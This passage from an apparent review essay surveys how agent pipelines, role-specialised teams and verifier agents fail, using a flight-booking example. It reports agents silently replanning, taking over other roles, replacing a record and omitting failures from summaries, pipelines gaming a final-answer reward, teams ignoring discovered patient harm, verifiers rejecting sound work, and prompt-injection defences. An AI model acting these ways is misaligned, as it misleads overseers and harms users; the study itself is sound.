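for fare in fares:
    conditions = get_conditions(fare)
    if ask_model("Is this ticket refundable?", conditions, answer=bool):
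        refundable.append(fare)
book_flight(cheapest(refundable), max_price=400)
```

This improves considerably on the ReWOO plan. The interpreter always opens the fare conditions before it books, and a correctly written booking tool never pays more than 400 euros. Text on the airline's website cannot add a step that emails the user's passport to a stranger. But a model still reads the conditions and returns true or false for each fare. If it returns "true" for a voucher, the program follows the plan and books the 360-euro ticket.

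When the plan is wrong, the interpreter cannot use judgement to correct it. If no fare qualifies, the last line probably fails with an error, which is inconvenient but harmless, but if a fare qualifies for a bad reason, the program continues. A planner can write branches for situations it foresees. In an extension of CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, for example, the planner can include a branch for a cookie banner. A quarantined model reports whether the banner is on the screen, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The model cannot add a new branch, but a mistaken or manipulated answer can still select the wrong one.

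Estimates differ on how much this protection reduces task success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against hostile instructions. But Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. These checks can block a tool call because of where its inputs came from, so this loss comes from controlling data and adds to any loss from fixing the order of steps.

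Garby and Gordon built an agent that labels every value with its source and enforces its rules at all times. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Its security guarantees have machine-checked proofs, which are much stronger evidence than any benchmark score. But these guarantees concern which data can influence which actions, and a voucher that the airline honestly describes in its own fare conditions would not break any such rule.

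For well-defined questions, running a whole plan without consulting the planner after each step may hurt performance very little. The plan-first agents that Otani and colleagues tested usually did about as well as step-by-step agents, even when the tools were made stricter, for instance by requiring exact database field names. In many cases, both kinds of agent lost less than 5 percentage points. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost 18 points when working step by step and 8 with a full plan. However, the plan-first agents replanned only when a call returned no valid result. That rule would not trigger replanning in the voucher case, because the fare search returns a valid list.

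### Programs written by experts

In CaMeL, a language model writes the program, so the program can contain the model's mistakes. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an expert writes or approves the program in advance, and the language model only fills in certain steps. The model might choose a restaurant from a list or summarise an error log, but it never chooses which step comes next.

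One of their examples comes from a live system that diagnoses memory failures on servers. The diagnosis includes a snapshot of the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so engineers must first stop sending users to it. The program does not take the snapshot until they have. Qiu and colleagues report that about six snapshots per quarter had previously been taken on servers still in use, and that the number fell to zero. The model only suggests a cause and a repair, and a person reviews each draft report. These figures come from company records, not a controlled experiment, but it is easy to see why the check works.

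This system also checks for failed assumptions. If the snapshot contains nothing suspicious, the program stops at that step and reports the problem. When Qiu and colleagues removed the check, the model received an empty result and made up a cause.

On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents write itineraries that must satisfy many rules, they report that their agent met every rule in 36% of cases. ATLAS, a Google system of several cooperating agents, did so in 18% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. To distinguish the effect of knowing the rules from that of being forced to follow them, they also gave rival agents all the rules their own agent used, as text. On 100 tasks, ATLAS then scored 24.5, a ReAct agent 17 and their own agent 37.2.

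The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers do not fit together well:

- The study counts only 11 violations of commonsense rules, such as not visiting a restaurant twice, against 275 for ATLAS. Yet its main results show that 46% of the agent's itineraries broke at least one such rule.
- The score in the 100-task comparison is supposedly the average share of rules met, which would be about 71 for their agent according to the main results.
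- The agent's main percentages are exact fractions of 180, the number of validation tasks, although the study reports testing on 1,000 others.

The margin over ATLAS is therefore uncertain. Enforcement also helped only with the rules that the program checked. The agent violated the user's explicit demands, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues explain that their program concentrated on the commonsense rules and did not check these demands. They expect that adding those checks would close the gap.

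Writing the checks takes work. The three programs whose length Qiu and colleagues report have 87 to 332 lines. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which somebody had to resolve before any program could follow them. This effort makes sense for a diagnosis that runs 40 times a week. For open-ended problems, Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, their agent and a ReAct agent both failed some tasks on plant growth and genetics that required discoveries no fixed procedure could anticipate.

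### What enforcement fixes inside a step

These systems can pass the fidelity test for the order of steps by construction, so nobody needs to measure how often the executor follows the plan. Within a step, the guarantee covers only what the plan specifies. The Lisbon program fixes the booking tool and the 400-euro limit. It also requires the model's answer about refunds to be true or false, but it can't ensure that the answer is right. The guarantee is weak in Oota and colleagues, where the predefined executor fixes only which hint the model sees next. TAPE provides a strong guarantee because it fixes the whole action, but only after a model has proposed it.

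Silent replanning can therefore still happen inside a step. Suppose the user has told the assistant that a voucher does not count as a refund, but the planner has left this out of the question in the program. The model could then reject a voucher on one fare and accept it on the next. The log would still show every step running in the planned order, so the run would get a perfect score on a check of step order.

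The usual remedy is to replace the model's judgement with a rule that software can apply. If the airline's system had a field for the type of refund, the program could require the value "cash", and the model would have nothing to decide about vouchers. If the information exists only as prose in the fare conditions, a model has to interpret it, and the most the program can do is stop and show the user the result. If the user wants only the 385-euro ticket, the program has to ask them to approve that specific ticket, which it can do only after the search has found it.

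## Whether specialised agents keep to their roles

By giving each agent one job, role-specialised systems try to control which agent makes the decisions that an enforced plan leaves open. To book the flight to Lisbon, a researcher could collect the fares and their conditions, a planner could choose a ticket, an executor could book it, and a verifier could compare the booking with the user's request.

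This improves on ReWOO in one respect. The planner starts after the researcher has finished, so it can name the 385-euro ticket, and the user can approve that ticket before the executor pays. But role drift, in which an agent does work assigned to another role, removes the boundary between deciding and acting, even though the diagram of the system stays the same.

### How developers keep roles apart

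MetaGPT, an open-source system from 2023, is an early model for role-specialised pipelines. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe it as an assembly line that simulates a software company. Its developers wrote the standard operating procedures of different jobs into the agents' prompts, and the work passes from role to role in a fixed order. ChatDev, from the same year, also simulates a software company, but its agents talk in pairs during the design, coding and testing phases.

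Making agents act in a fixed order does not ensure that they keep to their roles. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) point out in *ATC* that an agent can violate its role inside a valid workflow. A verifier could write a new plan instead of checking the old one, and the workflow would still pass the new plan to the next agent.

An agent can ignore its role prompt, as it can an advisory plan, and in many systems the same model plays every role. Tool permissions are stronger, because software blocks any tool call outside an agent's role. A research agent without a payment tool cannot book a flight, whatever it writes. Developers can also give each agent a separate context, so that it has only the information the other agents send it.

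### A researcher that selects and acts

A researcher agent, whose role is to gather information, usually runs its own loop of interleaved reasoning and acting. Cemri and colleagues built a team for AppWorld, a benchmark with mock versions of everyday apps, and had a supervisor talk to one specialist per app. They derived the specialists from a ReAct agent. The search agent in Jia and colleagues' logs also did its own planning.

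Each such agent goes through all four stages of the human-factors model, though its role is named after only the first. The research agent in the Lisbon example would decide which sites to search, when to stop and which fares to report. If it left out the 385-euro fare, the planner could not choose that fare and the user could not approve it. The agent might also act, by starting a checkout that holds a seat.

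Separate contexts make these choices harder to notice because the planner receives only the researcher's report. In one AppWorld run, the phone specialist had the required username format but did not send it to the supervisor, which did not request it and repeatedly failed to log in.

### Eleven agents in a simulated company

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested all these forms of separation together. Their benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments: IT, human resources, customer service, shared services, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent has its own prompt, memory and tools, and its own identity token for each business system. The servers reject calls without a valid token. If a task needs a tool from another department, the agent has to delegate that part in a message.

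The benchmark has 200 workflow tasks, such as updating a personnel record or submitting code, and 100 approval tasks, in which finance, legal and procurement specialists judge a request against written policies. The approval specialists can only read documents, which separates deciding from acting, since a specialist that approves a contract has no tool for carrying it out.

Sixty of the 300 tasks are chains of two or three subtasks, and a chain fails if any subtask fails. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by some of the 12 models.

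| Model | All tasks | Single workflows | Chained workflows | Single approvals | Chained approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 | 61.3 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3 | 40.6 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.0 | 19.4 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 40.0 |

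Newer models would probably do better. The totals can be low even when most agents do their own jobs correctly. On the single tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agents did their part correctly 88% of the time on average. If a task needs four agents and each independently succeeds 88% of the time, all four succeed only 60% of the time.

Many failures happened when one agent handed work to another. Agents did not delegate, delegated without the necessary information, or delegated too early. For example, a developer asked the testing agent to edit a file on a branch that did not exist yet. The agent that maintains help articles passed 64% of the time when it started the task, but 34% when the human-resources agent started it. Its job was much the same in both cases, but in the second it depended on what earlier agents passed on.

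Some agents also took on other agents' work. In one chained task, Qwen3.5-122B, as the agent responsible for emails and meetings, handled both correctly but then tried to update a help article itself. It lacked the tools, so the article stayed unfinished. In other tasks, a developer agent wrote the testing agent's checklist and then delegated the same step, which failed because the file already existed. Both agents use the same code-hosting service, so permissions did not stop the developer. Permissions can stop an agent from doing another's work only where their tools differ, and even then they cannot make it delegate.

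They also do nothing about a bad decision within a role. Asked to update incident INC_051, one agent searched for it with the wrong kind of identifier, concluded that it did not exist and created a new incident, INC_101. The other agents then linked their work to the new record. The final summary mentioned the substitution, but by then emails had gone out. In another task, GPT-5.4 failed to create a calendar event, carried on, and did not mention the event in its summary.

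All of these agents were prompted to act without permission and not to ask the user for information or confirmation, so the results show how well the roles work without a human checkpoint.

### The MAST taxonomy

EntCollabBench gives good examples of role drift but does not count them. Cemri and colleagues counted role violations and 13 other kinds of failure in 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems. Six experts read about 150 logs, spending more than 20 hours each, and developed MAST, a taxonomy of these failures. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. On a sample that experts had also labelled, its labels agreed well with theirs (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

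| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Coordination | Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
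| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are percentages of all labelled failures rather than of runs. By this count, role disobedience is a minor problem. Missing, incomplete and incorrect verification together make up 17.3% of failures, more than ten times the share for role disobedience.

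Reasoning–action mismatch, in which an agent reasons towards one action but takes another, is also much more common, at 13.2%. In the terms used for plans, this is a failure of fidelity inside a single agent, and dividing the work among more agents does not prevent it.

Role disobedience can still matter when it occurs. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%, a gain of three tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the gain was less than one percentage point. Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how developers organise the agents, so better models alone will not remove them. These small gains only weakly support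 that view, and most of the logs came from GPT-4o and other models that are now old.

### From 1.5% of failures to 27% of turns

Maliha and colleagues found far more role drift. They ran teams of ten agents, with roles such as planner, retriever, verifier and executor, on EntCollabBench and two other benchmarks. An automated judge decided whether each turn fitted the agent's role. When all ten agents used the same model and only prompts defined the roles, 72.6% of turns on EntCollabBench were in role. A fixed order of handoffs in the style of MetaGPT raised this to 82.6%. In teams of twelve that mixed at least five model families, the figures were 67.4% with prompts alone and 78.2% with fixed handoffs. Their method, ATC, checks each message against an explicit contract for the role and rewrites the message before other agents see it. With ATC, 91.8% of turns in the same-model team were in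 role.

The 1.5% in MAST is a share of failures, whereas the 27% here is a share of turns. A run can contain many failures, so a problem that occurs in many runs can still be a small share of all failures. When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama 7B, a weak open-weight model, Cemri and colleagues found role disobedience in 45 of 100 runs, but it made up only 5.6% of the 801 labelled failures in those runs.

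Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, counted in yet another way, by the share of tasks in which at least one agent did work described in another agent's instructions. They used 1,200 software tasks.

| Study | What the rate counts | System | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Labelled failures that are role disobedience | Seven systems | 1.5% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Runs with role disobedience | ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | 45% |
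| Cemri and colleagues | Runs with role disobedience | MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B | 12% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Runs with role disobedience | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Runs with role disobedience | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tasks with any role drift | ChatDev, Qwen2.5 7B | 43% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tasks with any role drift | MetaGPT, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% |
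| Maliha and colleagues | Turns out of role | Ten agents, prompts only | 27% |
| Maliha and colleagues | Turns out of role | Ten agents, fixed order | 17% |

The different denominators do not fully explain the gap between the two studies' rates. If 27% of turns were out of role and drift occurred at random, 96% of ten-turn runs would contain at least one such turn, more than twice the rate that Yang and colleagues found. Maliha and colleagues probably also used a stricter standard, with more and narrower roles. In one of their examples, an agent responsible for storing notes wrote, "The user should choose option B because it is cheaper." In another, an executor announced that it would mark a request as approved. Each counts as one turn out of role, but only the second could remove a person's control over an action.

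The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that automated judging may be biased. They report that 68.1% of turns were in role for a single agent that did all the work, only 4.5 points below the team with role prompts. That score is hard to interpret because a single agent has no colleagues whose work it could take over.

A fixed order seems to help agents keep to their roles. It reduced drift on all three benchmarks in Maliha and colleagues' study, and MetaGPT had less role disobedience than ChatDev with both open-weight models in the table. MetaGPT and ChatDev also differ in other ways, so comparing them is only suggestive. Even with the fixed order, about one turn in six was out of role.

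Yang and colleagues reported that ChatDev tasks with role drift scored 21% lower on quality and took 86% longer. Difficult tasks might cause both the drift and the poor results, but an experiment that reduced drift also suggests that drift contributes to those results. They trained a small detector to recognise role drift from a model's internal activations, and adjusted the activations towards the assigned role when drift seemed likely. The share of ChatDev tasks with drift fell from 43% to 8%. Across the two systems, quality rose by 10% to 11% and tasks finished at least one and a half times as fast. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from a provider usually cannot use it.

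Larger models in the same family drifted less, though a 14-billion-parameter model still drifted in 36% of tasks. All of these models are far weaker than current frontier models, so these rates are not a reliable guide to pipelines built on those.

### Keeping the role and missing its duty

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, turn subordinate agents' reports into a decision or a summary. An agent can stay within this role and still do the job badly, for instance by counting votes when it should weigh arguments. The researchers wrote the reports in advance and changed one feature at a time.

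In a simulated parliamentary inquiry, an agent acting as committee chair had to report what witnesses had said. Two claims in each inquiry came with two stated limitations each, such as a small sample or a restricted scope. The chair left out both limitations for 20% to 65% of the ones it cited, depending on the model. A pipeline for booking flights could easily fail in the same way. The researcher might find that a fare is refundable only as a voucher, while the planner receives only the word "refundable".

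The agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. As judges in court cases, they repeated a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings.

In a simulation of academic peer review, an area chair made a recommendation after reading a paper and four reviews, and a programme chair made the final decision. In the hard condition, three vague reviews argued against the paper's real outcome, while one detailed review supported it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% with Claude Opus 5 to 71% with GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model.

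Some of those decisions may have been independent judgements. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the real outcome just as often when it saw only the paper, so the vague reviews apparently had no net effect on it. They raised GLM-5.3's rate of disagreement by 47 percentage points.

The programme chair could overrule the area chair but agreed with it in 933 of 944 cases, so a second decision-maker added almost nothing. Spelling out each role's duties in the prompt reduced how often the chairs followed a majority that had written vague reviews, from 48% to 28%. It also reduced how often they followed a majority that had written detailed reviews, from 99% to 91%, so part of the effect may have been a general tendency to follow majorities less.

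### Training on the final answer alone

Developers can also train a whole pipeline at once, rewarding it whenever the final answer is correct. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) found in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* that this training can make a system more accurate while its agents abandon their roles.

Their first pipeline answers questions that require several facts. A decomposer reads the question and some passages and writes simpler sub-questions, which a solver answers in order. The decomposer should refer to earlier answers by number, without writing them out. One question asked which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer should have asked where Imperial is and then which county borders #1. Instead, it found the first answer in the passages and wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the later sub-questions, doing part of the solver's job.

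The share of sub-questions containing an answer planted in this way rose from 14% before training to 60% after it, tripling within a single round. Accuracy rose from 24% to 55% over the same period. The solver was much weaker than the decomposer, so planting answers was an easy way to earn the reward.

In the second pipeline, a reader answers yes-or-no questions from a retrieved Wikipedia passage. Cao and colleagues tested whether the reader used the passage by changing facts in it. For example, they changed Mount Diablo's location from California to Nevada and asked whether it was in the same state as Mount Tamalpais. A reader that keeps to its role should answer no. Training lowered the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 86% to 54%, close to the 51% expected from a reader that ignores passages. (Their results table gives 59% near the end of training.) Retrieved passages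 are sometimes wrong, so answering from memory was often the safer way to earn the reward.

To measure how well a role survives training, Cao and colleagues compare the model's predictions under two prompts. The role prompt describes the agent's job, and the neutral prompt leaves out the restrictions. For each possible next token *v*, given the text so far *h*, the effect of the role is

*u*(*h*, *v*) = log *p*(*v* | *h*, role prompt) − log *p*(*v* | *h*, neutral prompt)

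Suppose the role prompt raises the probability of "#1" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of "Pecos" from 0.4 to 0.1. The values of *u* are then about 1.10 and −1.39. If both are zero after training, the role prompt no longer affects this choice.

Their method, Role Anchor, penalises such changes during training. It takes the five most likely tokens at each position and subtracts their average *u* from each value, because adding the same amount to every token's *u* would not change the model's behaviour. With *ū* for the adjusted values, the penalty is the average of

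(*ū*<sub>now</sub> − *ū*<sub>before training</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

over tokens and positions. In the example with two tokens, the adjusted values before training are about 1.24 and −1.24, so losing the effect entirely would give a penalty of 1.54. Training then maximises the reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strictly the agents must keep to their roles.

| Measure, near the end of training | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
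|---|---|---|
| Decomposer pipeline: accuracy | 55% | 30% |
| Decomposer pipeline: sub-questions with planted answers | 60% | 14% |
| Reader pipeline: accuracy | 45% | 38% |
| Reader pipeline: answers that follow the altered passage | 59% | 87% |

A penalty that held the decomposer to its role removed an average of 86% of the pipeline's gain in accuracy across three training runs, with a spread of 19 points either way. Calculated from the mean accuracies instead, the figure is 82%. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning was the decomposer doing the solver's work. That is plausible with so weak a solver, but the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. Medium-strength penalties left accuracy lower than the strongest one did, which would be odd if the penalty only removed answers the decomposer had planted.

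The models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the decomposer, half a billion for the solver and 3 billion for the reader, and the tests used only 200 and 176 questions. Larger models might stray from their roles less, particularly if the solver can do its own job. But the incentive to stray does not depend on size, because the reward for the final answer is the same whichever agent worked it out.

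Only one of these two kinds of drift is easy for a person to see. Anyone reading the sub-questions can notice that "Pecos County" appears before the solver has found it, but an answer from memory looks the same as an answer from the passage, so the reader's log would seem normal. Similarly, a flight researcher trained only on completed bookings could open the fare conditions, ignore them and report the refund terms it remembered.

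## What a verifier agent catches and misses

A verifier agent is the obvious safeguard against a researcher agent that answers from memory or an executor that departs from its plan. However, Cemri and colleagues traced 17.3% of the failures in their logs to missing or faulty verification.

The four-stage model has no stage for verification. A verifier goes through its own stages to check another agent's work. For the Lisbon flight, it might collect the user's request and the booking confirmation, analyse whether they match, and choose between "pass" and "fail". It can overlook or misread something at any of these stages, just as the executor can. Adding a verifier creates a boundary between deciding and acting only if the system waits for the verdict before it acts.

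### Before, during and after execution

A verifier can check the plan before execution, each step during it, or the result at the end. Suppose the user has approved the 385-euro ticket and the executor silently switches to the 360-euro one.

| Check | What the verifier needs | Can it detect the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, before execution | The request and the plan | No, the switch has not happened yet |
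| Each step, before it runs | The plan and the proposed tool call | Yes, in time to stop the booking |
| Final result | The plan, the action log and the outcome | Yes, but only after the purchase |

Checking the plan is still useful when a rule requires one action to follow another. One rule in *Soteria* requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that examines one call at a time can block a bad write, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards. A plan checker can reject any plan that omits this step.

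The step check, however, prevented most of the violations. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, checking plans alone reduced rule violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. When software also checked every call before it ran, violations fell to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because the step check enforces the same rules that define a violation. More interestingly, blocking calls did not reduce the share of tasks completed, probably because the executor could consult the plan for another way forward.

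Another kind of step check compares what the agent expected with what happened. In *As Expected?* (2026), a verifier judged 202 of 232 easy cases correctly (87%), but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), where it had to work out how objects or their relations had changed. This check would miss the switched ticket, because an executor that has switched to the cheaper fare expects to book that fare, so the outcome matches its expectation.

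### What the verifier needs to see

The outcome alone is a poor guide to whether an executor followed its plan. In one household task from Oota and colleagues, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second one. According to the log, the executor instead tried to take the second pillow straight after taking the first. It finished by moving the second pillow to the sofa, so a verifier that checked only the sofa would have missed the deviation. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for planning agents on phones, warns of this problem and also warns that a verifier that requires one exact sequence of actions will reject valid alternatives.

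When one agent delegates work to another, the verifier may receive only the request and the reply. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, had seven models judge finished runs from four benchmarks, then hid the delegated part of each run and had them judge the runs again. Of the verdicts that were correct with the full log, 30.9% became wrong or unusable.

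Restoring the hidden part repaired 86.9% of these failures. In a smaller test with two models, asking again without new evidence repaired only 23% to 33%. Listing the actions and tools by name repaired 34% to 54%, and providing the exact log repaired 74% to 83%. A log that records only that an agent "opened the fare conditions" is therefore a weak basis for a verdict on the voucher, because the verifier needs the text of the conditions.

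The verifier's instructions affected how it failed. When Sheshanarayana and Goli hid the details inside combined operations, verifiers that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups started from different sets of correct verdicts. Before a purchase, a missing verdict is much better than a wrong one, because the system can then ask the user.

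### Hazards that nobody named

Even with a full log, a verifier may not know what to look for. No one had told the flight assistant to watch for vouchers. Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026), in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, built DiscRun-Bench to separate discovering a hazard from handling one that somebody has pointed out.

The benchmark has ten families of data-preparation tasks, with 33 variants. One file, for example, lists all the companies in the S&P 500 index in a single cell for each date. An agent that reads only the first company in each cell will produce a normal-looking table that tracks one stock. All versions of a task within a family use the same data, but each family includes a version that mentions no hazard, and most of the others name one. The scoring software checks separately whether the data are right and whether the agent reported the hazards.

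Without help, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 57% of the hazards that the prompt had not mentioned and 76% of those that a task required it to report. It missed only 1 of 19 problems with units, but all 18 cases where the documentation described the wrong file format.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then put the same model in a scaffold with four phases. Plan reads the task and lists goals, likely input files and topics the answer should cover. Run is the ordinary agent loop with this plan as advice. Verify reads the submitted answer and the result of an automatic format check. Resolve either sends corrections back to Run or flags the task for a person.

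| Measure | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 74% | 90% | 85% |
| Mean score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Tasks passed | 46% | 62% | 67% |

The verifier contributed very little to this improvement. Of the 0.181 gain in mean score, Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 0.103 to the Plan phase and 0.087 to more tolerant handling of answers that the model had wrapped in the wrong format. Retries after a failed check added 0.011, and tasks that scored worse subtracted 0.019. In some of those tasks, the executor ignored a constraint in the plan, and the verifier did not notice. A verifier that reads only the answer and a format check cannot easily catch this silent replanning. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest letting it run small tests on the files.

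The result comes from one model, and two weaker models gained nothing from the scaffold. The software also detects reported hazards by keyword, so an agent that writes more about possible problems could score higher. The gain remained when Chen and Arifuzzaman excluded tasks whose vocabulary overlapped with the scaffold's prompts. Asking about hazards before the work starts seems to help more than asking afterwards.

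### Responsibility for the whole system

In a team, each agent may check its own part while none checks the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models up to Mythos Preview. The manager divided each task into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage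 points below a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with the other two models.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. The gap in this task was 12 to 17 points for four models and 3 for Mythos Preview, so it does not reliably grow or shrink with model capability. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

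| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Before dividing the work, the manager also wrote a safety document stating the safety requirements. On the recommender, the lead alone made no statistically significant difference, so using the lead and the document together is the safer recommendation.

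Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and review by the manager. A coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system.

To find out why, they had a model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Teams tested less often than single agents, and when they found harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. On the sepsis task, taking these three behaviours into account reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the recommender it fell only from 12.4 to 10.4, so diffusion of responsibility explains little there. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not manipulate them, so the explanation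 is plausible but not proven.

A lower safety score partly reflects a different balance between safety and cost, and a hospital might have reasons to care about cost. Worryingly, though, many teams settled this balance without any agent looking at the result. Dividing the work into modules had left no agent responsible for this important decision.

### Verifiers that reject sound work

A verifier can also be too strict. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe search teams in which the verifier keeps rejecting answers that already meet the task's goal. They attribute this to the verifier putting its own aim of admitting only answers beyond doubt ahead of the team's aim. The repeated revisions waste effort and can turn a success into a failure.

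In one experiment, Qwen3 8B reviewed the answers of a smaller search agent on seven question-answering benchmarks and could reject each answer up to three times. The score was F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Review lowered the average from 42.7 to 41.6 and lengthened runs from 6.4 to 7.8 turns. After reinforcement learning, the same verifier raised the average to 44.9.

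The damage was greater in a team of five agents that already included a verifier. An untrained supervisor examined every handoff and could pass it, attach a note or send it back. F1 fell by 7.1 points, and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. Training turned this loss into a gain of 5.3 points. The loss may have come from the notes as well as the rejections. These models are also small, and stronger verifiers may do less damage. But even if each of four checks rejects sound work only 10% of the time, independently of the others, 34% of sound runs will be rejected at least once.

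A limit on rejections prevents endless revision but can let unreviewed work through. In the first experiment, the system delivered the latest answer without review after the third rejection. This is reasonable for a trivia question, but the same rule would let an executor make an unreviewed payment after three rejections. It would be safer to stop and ask a person at that point.

### When a verifier can stand in for a person

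The simplest verifier is the executor itself, with the same model and context. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs. They accepted 90% of correct solutions but detected only 61% of wrong ones.

How much a pass is worth also depends on how often the executor is right. Suppose 31 of 100 solutions are correct. About 28 of these pass, but so do about 27 of the 69 wrong ones, so a pass is right about half the time. This is close to the 51.5% that Luo and colleagues measured. If 90 of the 100 were correct, the same verifier's passes would be right 95% of the time. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement verifier gain:

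gain = *P*(correct | accepted) − *P*(correct)

The gain is about 20 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. A developer who reports only that 95% of accepted work is correct may therefore have a good executor and a mediocre verifier.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and that checking a different family's work brought the largest gains. Their tasks were puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a verifier that shares the executor's model can still help if it works in a separate context, concentrates on particular claims and looks up fresh evidence. In the flight example, the verifier should open the fare conditions itself instead of reading the executor's summary.

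Such a verifier could answer some questions in the user's place if it had the right evidence and the power to hold the booking. It could compare the pending booking with the 385-euro ticket that the user approved and stop the booking if they differ, though ordinary software could do this more reliably. But if the user has never said whether a voucher counts as a refund, the answer is not in the plan, the log or the fare conditions. A second model can detect that the question is open, but only the user can answer it.

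## What people can decide at a plan checkpoint

To get the user's answer about the voucher, an agent has to stop after the question comes up and before it pays. Splitting an agent into components creates points where it could stop, such as the handover from planner to executor. How useful a human checkpoint is at one of these points depends on what the person knows by then, what is left to choose and what the agent has already done.

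### Where each design could pause

The table compares the possible pauses for the flight to Lisbon. Some designs have two.

| Design | Possible pause | Known by then | Still to choose | Anything irreversible already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWOO | After the Planner finishes | The request and the steps | The ticket, and whether a voucher counts as a refund | No |
| LLMCompiler | After the planner finishes the task graph | The request and the steps | The ticket, and whether a voucher counts as a refund | No with streaming off, possibly with it on |
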